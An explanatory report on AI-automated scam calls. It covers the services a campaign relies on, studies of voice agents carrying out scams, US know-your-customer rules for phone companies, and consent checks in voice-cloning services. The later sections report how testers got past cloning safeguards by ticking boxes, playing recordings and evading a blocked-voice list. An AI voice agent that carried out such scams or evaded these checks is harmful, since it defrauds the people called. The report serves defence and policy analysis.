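# How voice and telephone companies detect and limit automated scam calling

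## How an automated scam call is made and who can see it

Automated scam calling is telephone fraud in which software places the calls and does some or all of the talking. It grew out of the robocall, a computer-dialed call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Robocalls can be legal, such as a clinic's appointment reminder, or illegal, such as a fraudster's message about a nonexistent tax debt. Older robocalls could only play a message, then wait for a key press or transfer the call to a person. Software can now hold the whole conversation, using a language model to write the replies and synthetic speech to voice them. Researchers call phone fraud "vishing", short for voice phishing, whether a person or a program does the talking.

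An automated scam campaign depends on other companies to supply the language model, the voice, the phone numbers and the lines, and on a phone company to ring the victim's phone. Any of these firms can turn the customer away or cut off the service if it notices the fraud. But each sees only part of the campaign, and which part depends on its place in the chain.

### The path of one call

A scammer who pretends to work in a bank's fraud department, for example, can start most easily by opening an account with a voice-agent platform, a service that combines a language model, speech recognition, synthetic speech and a phone line. The scammer writes instructions for the agent and uploads a list of numbers. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of such systems on bank support calls, lists Vapi, ElevenLabs and Retell among the companies that sell them and describes two designs.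 In a cascade, one model transcribes the person on the line, a language model decides what to say, and a third model turns the reply into speech. A speech-to-speech system uses a single model that takes in and produces sound.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a voice phishing, or "vishing", system that the researchers built from commercial services: Twilio for the phone line, Google for transcription, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for the replies and ElevenLabs for the voice. The operator supplied a phone number, the target's name and a persona with a purpose, a tone and a backstory. Once the target picked up, ViKing ran a loop in which Twilio streamed the target's voice to the program, Google's service turned it into text, and the program sent that text to OpenAI along with the persona and the conversation so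 far. The reply went in pieces to ElevenLabs, which turned it into speech that was played to the target over the phone line.

OpenAI received both sides of the conversation as text. Google received only the target's side, and ElevenLabs, which turned the bot's text into speech, received only the bot's lines. Twilio carried all the sound and knew which number the system had dialled.

The originating provider is the phone company that puts the call onto the public telephone network. It has an account for whoever placed the call, and it passes along a caller ID number. US providers generally sign this number under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN so that later companies can check it. A scammer who shows a number without the right to use it is "spoofing". Many calls then pass through one or more intermediate providers, which carry traffic between other phone companies. When a call comes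 from abroad, the first US company to take it is a gateway provider. In the Federal Register (2022), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, called these companies' networks the key entry point for foreign robocalls. Finally, the terminating provider, the victim's own carrier, rings the phone.

In the ordinary course of business, each party observes roughly the following.

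| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-agent platform | Account and payment details, the agent's instructions, the list of numbers, the length and number of calls, and the words and sound of both sides | Whether the customer really works for the bank; complaints that victims make to their carriers |
| Model host (runs the language model) | The account that sends the requests, the instructions, both sides as text | In a cascade, the sound; often the phone numbers |
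| Speech-synthesis service | The account, the chosen or cloned voice, the caller's half of the script | The victim's replies; in many set-ups, the number dialled |
| Originating provider | Its customer's account, the caller ID, every call that customer places through it | The script; calls that the same scammer places through other providers |
| Intermediate provider | Which company handed over the call, both numbers, time and length | Who the caller is; the script |
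| Terminating provider | The caller ID and its signature, the pattern of calls to its own subscribers, their complaints | Who the caller is; the script; calls to other carriers' subscribers |
| Handset | The number and the sound of both sides | Every other call in the campaign |

Phone companies carry the sound of every call but do not normally listen to it. They can record calls when a customer asks, a service Twilio sells for a quarter of a cent per minute. Voice platforms handle the words of a call by default, though customers may ask them to keep less. Retell lists an opt-out from recording and transcription, and ElevenLabs' *Drive growth with AI calling software* advertises a "zero retention mode". Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want such settings, but scammers would like them too.

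The handset is the only place in the phone network where software could follow the conversation as the victim hears it. The detector in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) scores a call's speech in overlapping ten-second windows during the call. It would have no data on the thousands of similar calls to other people, which carriers can count.

Resale further limits what the model host can see. When a platform rents a language model on its customers' behalf, the host's customer is the platform, and one account may carry the conversations of many unrelated businesses.

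A scammer can also do without some of these companies. Open-source frameworks such as Pipecat can replace the hosted platform, and anyone with suitable hardware can run freely available speech and language models. Meyer and colleagues tested eleven systems, one of which used only NVIDIA models available for self-hosting. It completed 43.0% of its calls correctly, the lowest share, compared with 71.0% for the best system. The test covered only one such set of models, without fine-tuning, so a scammer who tuned the models or chose better ones might narrow the gap.

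A scammer cannot avoid the phone companies, because a call to an ordinary phone number has to enter the network somewhere and leave it at the victim's carrier. Scammers can avoid the voice companies, which know more about the conversation than the phone companies do, and this makes the calls harder to stop.

### What automated conversation changed

Scammers could already dial large numbers of people cheaply, but every call that got past the recording needed a person to hold the conversation. Figueiredo and colleagues note that voice phishing had a higher success rate than email phishing but scaled badly for this reason. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance scams for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, most of them trafficked workers from compounds in Southeast Asia. They found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people did the scripted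 early conversation. Those scams run on text messages, so the figure is only a rough guide to the labour involved in phone fraud.

An automated call costs 9.1 cents a minute at Retell's published prices, which date from the time of the models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That includes 7 cents for an ElevenLabs voice, 0.6 cents for a small language model and 1.5 cents for the phone line. Using a stronger model from the same list adds about five cents a minute.

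Capacity for simultaneous calls is just as easy to buy. According to Retell's *Understand concurrency & limits*, a new customer can run 20 calls at once and raise that limit from a dashboard, and a single agent can handle any number of calls within it. Retell says it sets limits partly to prevent misuse. ElevenLabs advertises thousands of parallel calls, replies in under a second and more than 90 languages. Both companies sell these as ordinary products, and the figures are their own claims.

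Live replies probably matter more than either. Unlike a recording, an agent can answer a victim who asks which branch is calling. It can also ask for a one-time security code when the code is useful, which a recorded message can do only clumsily.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o a voice, a web browser and short instructions for each of five scams, such as taking over a bank account or collecting a gift card code for a fake tax agent. Their paper, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, was the first published test of whether AI agents can carry out phone scams. They ran each scam five times, and the agent succeeded in nine of the 25 runs (36%), with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. The bank transfer was the hardest and worked only once. In that run, the agent took 26 actions in about three minutes to log in with the victim's password, ask for the security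 code and move the money. Many of the failures in other scams came from misheard usernames and passwords.

Each successful run cost an average of less than $0.75 in fees to the model's provider. That excludes failed runs, so the cost per success was higher, though still small. The larger limitation is that the researchers played the victim themselves and acted credulous. They tested whether the software could carry out the steps of a scam, but not whether it could persuade a real target.

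A month earlier, Figueiredo and colleagues had tested how well their automated caller, ViKing, could persuade people. They recruited 240 people online to play employees of an invented company who held sensitive information, and ViKing phoned them. It got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the most explicit one. A successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Participants lost nothing by giving away a fictitious company's secrets, so real victims might be more careful, and the researchers say that the results do not carry over directly. I would put more weight on the fall from 77% to 33%, because both groups were tested under the same artificial conditions.

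Later studies with small samples support the same conclusion. In the study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 people texted for a week with a language model and a human operator, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the operator's. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the opening seconds of scam calls, half of them in synthetic voices. They judged 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Two speakers recorded all the human clips, so the way those two read a script may explain some of the errors. Even so, the results give little support to the advice to listen for a robotic voice.

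In 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested current voice agents on the kinds of actions that GPT-4o got wrong in 2024. The agents handled 63.1% of 3,300 simulated support calls to a fictional bank correctly from start to finish. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between the 2024 test's 36% and this 63.1% doesn't measure progress. Several of the 2026 agents also ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was no longer new, and stronger models would presumably do better.

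### Lawful calls and the US rule on AI voices

Legitimate businesses also use this technology. Meyer and colleagues describe banks using voice agents for card services and clinics using them for intake and reminders. ElevenLabs offers its agents for qualifying sales leads and for collecting debts, where the agent verifies a person's identity and negotiates a payment. As described, debt collection is very close to what a scam call does. A company that blocks every artificial voice asking for identity details and money will also block lawful debt collectors. Each such mistake is a false positive, meaning a legitimate caller, call or account that a company treats as fraudulent.

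In the United States, whether an automated call is lawful depends mainly on consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's February ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking. A caller who uses one therefore needs the prior express consent of the person called, except in emergencies and under some exemptions. The commissioners declined to exempt systems said to be as good as a live agent. They accepted that not every AI call is deceptive or annoying, but left recipients to decide whether to accept such calls.

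ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance*, a guide for the company's customers, states that marketing calls require written consent. For an informational call, such as an appointment reminder, the person only needs to have expressly agreed to such calls, for instance when giving their number. The caller must name the company at the start and respect calling hours.

Scammers will not ask for consent before calling, so the ruling alone stops few scams. But it makes the call unlawful whatever the caller says, and state attorneys general can sue on that basis.

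The Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has asked the FCC to narrow the rule by letting political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on calls to cellphones without prior consent. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that political speech deserves the same treatment as calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the request includes call limits and opt-outs, and it was still pending on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. If the FCC grants it, phone companies will carry more unsolicited AI calls that are legal, and an artificial voice will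 be weaker evidence of fraud.

### An invented campaign

Each company may see little of a scam campaign. In an invented example, meant to be plausible in size, a scammer posing as a bank's fraud department places 50,000 calls a day from 500 phone numbers, spread evenly over five originating providers. People answer 4% of the calls, so the scammer has 2,000 conversations a day.

At Retell's list prices, a day of calling costs roughly $650, which a scammer would recover from one victim who lost that amount. This assumes two-minute conversations, about the average length of a successful scam in the test by Fang and colleagues. Dialling accounts for $250 of the total, the conversations for $364, and renting the phone numbers for about $33.

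The 2,000 conversations total about 67 hours. Seven people working without pause could handle them in a ten-hour day, so at this scale the software mostly saves the scammer from finding, paying and managing a small call room. The benefit grows with longer conversations and larger campaigns.

Each company sees a different part of the campaign. If the campaign runs on one voice-agent platform, that platform handles all 2,000 conversations, using the same instructions for each. Each originating provider sees 10,000 calls a day from 100 numbers, or 100 per number, and 400 of those calls become conversations. A carrier that serves a fifth of the people on the list also receives 10,000 calls, but they come from all 500 numbers, so it sees about 20 a day from each. On average, fewer than one of those 20 is answered. A dentist's office confirming the next day's appointments could easily make 20 calls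 a day too.

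## Checking who the customer is

The scammer in the invented 50,000-call example must first open one account with a voice-agent platform and five with originating providers or companies that resell their lines. Each company can refuse the customer at sign-up, before anyone's phone rings. The checks at this stage are called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. The company collects facts about the customer, compares them with outside evidence and then unlocks a service, such as outbound calling. It may check again later if something prompts it to.

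An ID document can confirm who is opening the account, but not whether that person works for the bank whose name the agent will use. Impersonation scams depend on falsely claiming that connection.

### Two voice-agent platforms

Retell AI requires customers to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check before they can place outbound calls. It may approve an account automatically from the customer's registration details. If it can't, it asks for a government-issued ID, which customers in 83 countries can submit through Persona, an identity-verification company. Remaining cases go to a slower manual review. Customers from unlisted countries must send their company name, their use case and proof that they represent the company, and Retell decides based on risk and "business needs".

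Retell mentions a use case and proof that the customer represents the business only for customers who contact its support team, so a customer who passes the automatic check may have shown little more than plausible registration details. Retell advises some customers who fail to try again with a business email address, but doesn't promise that this will work. It doesn't publish what the automatic check compares. This is sensible because scammers could use that information, but it also means outsiders can't judge how hard the check is to pass.

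Retell also allows each person to verify only one account, and its system may flag someone who comes back with a different government ID. This rule prevents a scammer whose account Retell has closed from opening another with the same passport, so the scammer needs a new identity for each new account.

HighLevel, which sells marketing software that includes voice agents, relies less on the initial check and more on limiting calls afterwards. According to HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks*, the know-your-customer (KYC) check runs instantly when a customer turns on outbound calling, and the customer repeats it only if the business's ownership or legal details change. Each business location can then place only one call a minute and 100 a day, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the recipient's time zone, and only to US numbers. The software also rejects calls to anyone who has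 not opted in through a HighLevel form. For contacts gathered elsewhere, HighLevel leaves it to the customer to confirm written consent, which a scammer could do falsely.

The daily limit probably protects more people than the instant check. At 100 calls a day, one HighLevel location would need 500 days to place the calls that the invented campaign places in one day. To match that pace, the scammer would need 500 locations that had each passed KYC. Retell's starting limit of 20 simultaneous calls would barely slow the same campaign. Twenty lines could get through its 2,000 conversations in 200 minutes, plus the time spent on unanswered calls. HighLevel's limit would also prevent a hospital group with thousands of appointments a day from using the service for its reminders.

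### The existing duty on US phone companies

Voice-agent platforms set most of their own rules for checking customers. Originating providers in the United States, however, must by law take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing their customers and exercising due diligence. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes this duty and proposes to tighten it. The duty applies to a voice-agent platform only if the platform itself puts calls onto the network.

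The FCC has never prescribed particular steps for checking customers. In 2020 it told providers that they could choose their own measures as long as these actually restricted illegal calling, and it recommended caution with customers who wanted to place calls in large volumes. Because the duty depends on results, it is hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a provider may learn that its checks were inadequate only after the scam calls have gone out.

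In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had signed spoofed robocalls with incorrect STIR/SHAKEN attestations, the ratings of how well a provider knows the caller, because it had failed to use reasonable know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In the settlement, Lingo agreed to collect each business customer's legal name, place of formation, tax or registration number, physical address and working phone number. It also agreed to obtain proof, no more than six months old, that the business is in good standing where it was formed, and to confirm that the business has a commercial presence, such as a website or a shop. The FCC's plan for the whole industry includes many of the same requirements.

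### The FCC's proposal of April 2026

The FCC's commissioners voted 3–0 on 30 April 2026 to publish notice FCC 26-27, according to the law-firm alert *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026). DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026) describes the proposed change as a move from a principles-based duty to a detailed compliance framework. The FCC modelled the proposal on banking, where customer identification is a standard defence against money laundering.

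| Step | Any new or renewing phone customer (FCC's ideas) | Extra for high-volume customers (FCC's ideas) | Bank customers (existing rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Name, physical address, government ID number, alternate phone number | Intended use of the service; IP address the calls will come from | Name, date of birth, physical address, ID number |
| Verify | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Formation records, proof of good standing, a working phone number, outside records of the address, a website or storefront | Documents, or comparison with sources such as credit agencies and public databases |
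| Keep records | Four years after service ends | Four years after service ends | Five years after the account closes |

The four-year period for keeping customer records matches the time limit for penalties over spoofing and intentional robocall violations, so that investigators could still find out who the customer was. Banks may verify a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account. The FCC proposes requiring phone companies to collect the information before the customer can place a call, and it asks whether they should also have to verify it by then. The timing matters because a robocall campaign can do its damage in a day.

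Warning signs that would call for closer checking include a virtual office given as the physical address, a home address for a company, a newly created website or email address, a business not registered in the state where it claims to be, and payment in cryptocurrency. Many honest businesses would show several of these signs. For example, a bookkeeper who started up last month and works from home has a residential address, a new website and a new email account. The FCC presents the signs as reasons to ask for more documents, and they are useful for that, but providers that treated them as grounds for refusal would turn away many honest businesses.

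After service begins, a provider might have to check the customer again when something changes. The FCC's examples are a US company whose calls start to come from a foreign IP address and a dormant account that suddenly places large numbers of calls. The provider could then contact the customer, compare the details with a credit agency's records or check references with the customer's bank. The FCC also asks about re-checking everyone periodically instead, perhaps once a year. For automated scam calls, a trigger based on traffic looks much better, since a campaign could finish long before an annual review. The trigger also needs only the traffic that the originating provider already sees. HighLevel repeats its KYC check only when ownership or legal details change, so it would miss an account that changed hands informally.

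The FCC is still seeking comment on nearly all of this, including the data, the verification, the re-checks and the retention period. The only draft rule text attached to the notice sets a base penalty of $2,500 per call for breaking the know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Because that rule already exists, the FCC could adopt the penalty without settling any of the details, and providers would then face very large fines under a standard that still doesn't specify what information to collect.

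### The penalty for one day of calls

At $2,500 per call, the invented campaign's 50,000 calls in a single day would bring $125 million in fines, or $25 million for each of the five originating providers, which handled 10,000 calls each. This assumes the FCC counts every dialled call as a violation, including the 96% that nobody answered. It also assumes the FCC shows that each provider failed either to know its customer or to exercise due diligence, because the scam calls alone would not be enough for a fine. The FCC can raise a base fine for reasons such as repeated violations or the harm caused.

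The FCC considered fining providers per customer but objected that this would produce one base fine no matter how many calls the customer made. At Retell's list prices, the dialling, phone lines and number rental for the campaign cost about $343 a day. Even if all of that reached the originating providers, each would take in about $69 a day. With a $25 million fine, the expected penalty exceeds a day's revenue if the chance of being caught is greater than about one in 360,000. With a single fine of $2,500 per customer, a provider that kept the scammer for 37 days would earn more than the fine even if it was certain to be caught.

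However, a fine deters only those who expect to pay it. For a small reseller, a $25 million fine may be no worse than a $2.5 million one, because either would close the business, and an owner who expects to close it anyway loses little. *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026), a Techdirt article hostile to the plan, says the government does not collect its robocall fines. The FCC's legal position improved in June 2026, when, as Bode reported, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the agency over fines on AT&T and Verizon for their handling of location data. The per-call penalty would probably weigh most on established companies with money to lose, which are also the most likely to check their customers already.

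### Industry objections and the AI safe harbour

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the per-call fines could escalate quickly because the FCC leaves "high-volume" undefined. Each provider would decide for itself what counts as high-volume, and the FCC could dispute that decision after a scam came to light. The firm wants a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties, for providers that apply reasonable checks in good faith. It also asks the FCC not to penalise one-off administrative lapses and to fine providers only where an illegal call followed a failure to vet the customer.

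These requests are partly reasonable. A provider that checked a customer's records properly and was deceived has met its KYC duty at sign-up, and a fine in the millions would push it to refuse any customer who looked unusual. But the existing duty also covers what happens after sign-up. A provider that vetted the invented scammer carefully and then ignored 10,000 calls a day from a supposed dentist's office should still be held responsible.

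The other main dispute is over cost. Before the vote, WISPA, a trade group for smaller internet providers, raised concerns about the burden on small companies and pointed to existing industry guidelines. The FCC answers that many providers already run KYC checks and tentatively concludes that the extra cost will be minimal, but it gives no dollar figure. It also argues that new rules are needed because some providers "do not do enough", and those companies would have real expenses. Small firms make up about 92% of the 4,904 local phone carriers in the FCC's count, so an industry-wide average would be a poor guide to their costs. The FCC offers possible relief, including a later start date for small providers and permission to rely on sources such as credit reports, as credit card issuers may.

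Some practical problems with these checks have no obvious answer yet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the FCC does not explain what a provider should do when a customer has no alternate phone number to give. The FCC also asks which checks would be feasible in shops that sell prepaid SIM cards for phone companies, and whether prepaid customers can even place illegal calls in bulk. Sood (2026), in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*, reports that groups supporting abuse survivors fear the checks would make it harder for survivors to get or keep phone service. If prepaid phones turn out to play a small part in mass calling, limiting the heavier checks to high-volume accounts would avoid much of that harm. It would also match the risk, because automated calling makes money through volume.

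Banks took the other side. The American Bankers Association wrote to the FCC in favour of stronger KYC as a way to fight fraud.

The Voice on the Net Coalition and INCOMPAS, trade groups for internet-calling and competing phone companies, raised a looser arrangement in which the FCC would publish baseline expectations and shield companies that met them. The FCC asks for views on that idea and on a safe harbour for providers that use AI or other automated systems. Such a system might compare an applicant's documents, website and address with other records, then watch for traffic that doesn't fit the stated business. The FCC says that to qualify, a system would have to be "effective" at identifying bad actors and preventing illegal calls, but it gives no threshold and asks how these systems compare with checking documents.

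Whether a safe harbour helps depends on what providers must do to qualify. If buying an approved product were enough, providers would have a reason to choose the cheapest one and no reason to act on its warnings. If qualifying depended on results, such as how often a provider's customers turned out to be the source of scam calls, companies could choose their own tools but would still have to serve the rule's purpose. The FCC may be developing the measurements this would require. Keith (2026), in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*, reported in September that the agency was considering a way to measure how well phone companies tackle illegal robocalls.

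### Where the proposal stands

The FCC had not adopted a final know-your-customer (KYC) rule by early December 2026. Comments in the rulemaking were due by 25 June and replies by 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded know your customer rulemaking proceeding* (2026). The only robocall item on the agenda for the FCC's 30 September meeting was about how people opt out of calls (FCC, 2026). In November the agency adopted a related measure under which internet-based phone companies will need new certifications before they get direct access to US phone numbers (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The December items reported in Neenan's *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (2026) concern satellites, spectrum and broadcast ownership.

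Even if the FCC decided quickly, new requirements would take months to affect scammers. The agency has suggested that they take effect six months after the White House budget office approves the paperwork, so an order adopted in January 2027 would not bind providers before July. It has also suggested applying the rules mainly to new and renewing customers, so a scammer with a working account could keep it until renewal unless a change in traffic prompted a new check.

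### Stolen, bought and resold identities

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work better against invented identities than stolen ones. An invented company should fail a comparison with state registration records, and the FCC expects thorough verification to catch such fakes before any calls go out. Stolen details are harder to catch because they match the databases. Providers can make them less useful by asking for a document and confirming that the phone number belongs to the applicant, but if the scammer still gets through, the provider's records lead investigators to the victim of the identity theft.

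A person who sells or lends their own identity can pass all of these checks because the documents are genuine. A real company registered for the purpose can also pass, although its recent formation may count as a warning sign. The operators of scam compounds could force trafficked workers to let them use their identities. In such cases, investigators can use KYC records to find a real person to question, but that person may know little about the people in charge or live where US authorities cannot easily reach them.

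KYC can still raise the scammer's costs, by an amount that depends on how many calls one identity allows before the account is closed. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable identity costs $200 and that the company takes five days to notice the fraud and close the account. Under HighLevel's limit of 100 calls a day, the scammer can place 500 calls and, at the 4% answer rate, reach 20 people, so the identity adds $10 to the cost of each conversation. An account that can place all 50,000 calls a day yields 10,000 conversations in the same five days, so the identity adds only two cents to each. The calling itself costs about 33 cents per conversation. A one-time check therefore barely raises the scammer's costs if call volume is unlimited, but with a low starting limit it makes each conversation about thirty times as expensive, and faster detection raises the cost further.

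Resale also weakens the check, because a phone company may know the reseller or voice-agent platform it serves but not the customers of that business who place the calls. The Cloud Communications Alliance, another industry group, suggested letting providers rely on KYC that others had already performed. The FCC declined for now, describing this "KYC portability" as a possible loophole. If every company in a chain could rely on the one before it, a single careless reseller could let a scammer through. The FCC also asks whether providers should collect more information from customers who use dialling platforms with weak KYC.

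Phone numbers can also be resold through several companies before a caller gets them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) lists calls routed through resold numbers and calls from overseas among those that earlier measures had failed to stop. According to Mintz's *FCC proposes new numbering policies to combat illegal robocalls* (2026), the FCC in March 2026 proposed possible limits on reselling numbers through multiple levels and measures against "number cycling", the rapid rotation of caller numbers. INCOMPAS (2026) replied that the agency has no authority to restrict resale to a single level. If that view prevails, the FCC will rely more on requiring each phone company to check the companies that send it calls.

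A voice-agent platform can compare the customer's verified name with the agent's instructions, which phone companies usually cannot do. For example, it can detect that an account in the name of a landscaping business is running an agent that introduces itself as a bank's fraud department. This works even when the identity is genuine, including when the scammer has bought the account from someone who passed KYC honestly.

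There is little data on how well these checks work. The FCC cites an estimate that calling scams cost victims $850 million a year, but it doesn't estimate how much of that better KYC would prevent, and asks commenters whether collecting the information would reduce illegal calls. Liu and Quintin (2026), in *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predict that the plan will fail to reduce unwanted calls. Neither side has a controlled comparison. The companies have better evidence, because each platform knows how many of its verified accounts it later closed for fraud. Retell and HighLevel describe their checks in detail but don't include that number in their descriptions.

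## Consent checks in voice-cloning services

A voice-cloning service makes an artificial copy of a voice from a recording. Checking the customer's identity does not show whether the person in the recording agreed, because that person may be someone else. In its customer guide *Instant Voice Cloning*, ElevenLabs recommends a recording with one to two minutes of clear audio but accepts as little as ten seconds.

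*Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), Senate testimony for the nonprofit product tester Consumer Reports, describes the "grandparent scam", in which a caller claims that a relative has crashed a car or is in jail and needs money fast. Scammers used to imitate a young relative's voice roughly, but they can now clone it with audio from a social media video.

### What each check proves

The weakest check is a tick-box beside a sentence such as "I have the right to clone this voice". It proves only that someone using the account made the claim. A scammer will tick the box anyway, but the company can cite the false claim when it closes the account.

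A recorded consent statement is a stricter check because someone has to speak words of agreement. A scammer who has only a clip of a grandchild talking about a holiday can't supply that recording. However, anyone can read a statement aloud, so the service also has to check that the voice in the statement matches the voice in the sample. If the wording never changes, an old recording of the person reading it will also pass.

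Requiring customers to read a random text live guards against the use of old recordings to pass a consent check. ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice* describes how the company does this for its more realistic "professional" clones. After uploading voice samples, the customer has ten seconds to read the displayed text aloud. The software compares the voice in that reading with the voice in the samples. A customer who fails five times must ask for a manual check.

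ElevenLabs lets customers make professional clones only of their own voices. A customer can't clone a friend's voice even if the friend agrees, according to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* The friend has to make the clone on their own account and share it. This ties each clone to an account whose user could produce the voice on demand. ElevenLabs doesn't describe comparing that voice with any earlier record of the account holder, so an accomplice who spoke in the account holder's place would pass.

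| Check | What a pass proves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Someone claimed to have permission | A lie |
| Recorded consent statement | A voice spoke the words of agreement | Another person's voice, unless the service matches it to the sample; an old recording, if the wording is fixed |
| Random text, with the words checked | Someone produced the speech after the service issued the text | Another person's voice, unless the service matches it to the sample |
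| Random text, with the voice matched to the sample | The reader sounds like the person in the sample | A clone made elsewhere that reads the text |

Stricter checks also block honest people. In *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone*, ElevenLabs advises customers to match the style and sound of their original samples, and those who use up their attempts must wait 24 hours or contact support. People who have already lost the ability to speak are among those cloning helps most, but they can't read a new text aloud to pass the check, even if they have hours of old recordings.

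### Blocked-voice lists

A service can also refuse to clone particular people. ElevenLabs calls its list "No-Go Voices", and Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reports that it covers hundreds of public figures. ElevenLabs doesn't publish the details, but such systems generally use a neural network to turn the uploaded sample into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes how a speaker sounds regardless of the words spoken. Two recordings of one person should produce similar numbers. The software compares the new voiceprint with each protected person's and refuses the upload if any similarity score passes a threshold.

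If the service raises the match threshold, it blocks fewer strangers who happen to sound like a senator but misses more poor or altered recordings of the senator. If an unrelated voice passed the threshold once in 10,000 comparisons, for example, about 3% of honest uploads would match someone on a list of 300 people by chance.

ElevenLabs introduced its list of blocked voices after a scammer used its tools in a robocall that imitated President Biden before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that its reporters got around the early block and cloned Biden, as well as celebrities such as Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company still blocks "celebrity and other high risk voices", but acknowledges that its safeguards may sometimes miss malicious users.

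A list of public figures does not protect an ordinary grandchild, because it would not normally include them and the service therefore has no voiceprint to compare with the upload. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reported that Deborah Del Mastro of California told a Senate committee in July 2026 that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice during an ordeal lasting five and a half hours.

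Adding everyone to the list would not work either. At the same error rate, an honest upload would falsely match about 100 people on a list of one million. The company would also have to store a million people's voiceprints. Even a correct match would not prove misuse, since the grandchild might be uploading their own voice to make an audiobook. The service would still need proof of consent.

### The Consumer Reports test

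In March 2025, Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A scammer could try the same thing with audio from someone's online video.

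ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked the researchers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but NBC Miami reported that the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript had the best safeguard, which required the speaker to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami described the statement as hard to fake without a clone from another service, but in March 2025 such a clone was easy to get from the four companies that required only a declaration.

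The services also collected little information about their customers. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked for only a name and an email address. ElevenLabs charged $5, which would normally leave a payment record as well.

In its reply, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, the random-text check, the No-Go list and plans to add signed data to its audio files to show where they came from. Customers could bypass the random-text check by choosing an instant clone and ticking the box instead. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

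Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that some information came from the companies themselves and that not all of them replied. These limits hardly affect the main result, since one successful clone is enough to show that a tick-box does not prevent unauthorized cloning. They matter more for what happens after a voice is cloned, because the test did not measure how often scammers use these services or how quickly the companies close scammers' accounts.

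Consumer Reports asked the companies to add a technical way to confirm consent. Grace Gedye, the policy analyst who wrote the report, also argued that some of the products may already break consumer protection law. More than 75,000 people later signed a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to hold cloning companies accountable, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

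### What the services require now

| Service | Check in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | No later change confirmed |
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box | Tick-box for instant clones; random text and voice match for professional clones |
| Lovo | Tick-box | No later change confirmed |
| PlayHT | Tick-box | Closed |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | No later change confirmed |
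| Speechify | Tick-box | Random text and voice match for clones made through its programming interface; in Speechify Studio, an unchecked script and a tick-box as of July 2026 |

Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025, and the service shut down on 31 December, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page published by its competitor ElevenLabs. PlayHT's users lost their cloned voices.

According to ElevenLabs' guide for instant clones, the customer uploads or records audio, names the voice, confirms having "the right and consent" to clone it, and saves it. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, an article by Limebear on ElevenLabs' site, also lists only a consent confirmation for instant clones. The company's developer page, *Voice cloning*, conflicts with both by describing a voice check for instant and professional clones alike. The guide is probably the better evidence, since it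 lists the steps in order and none is a voice check.

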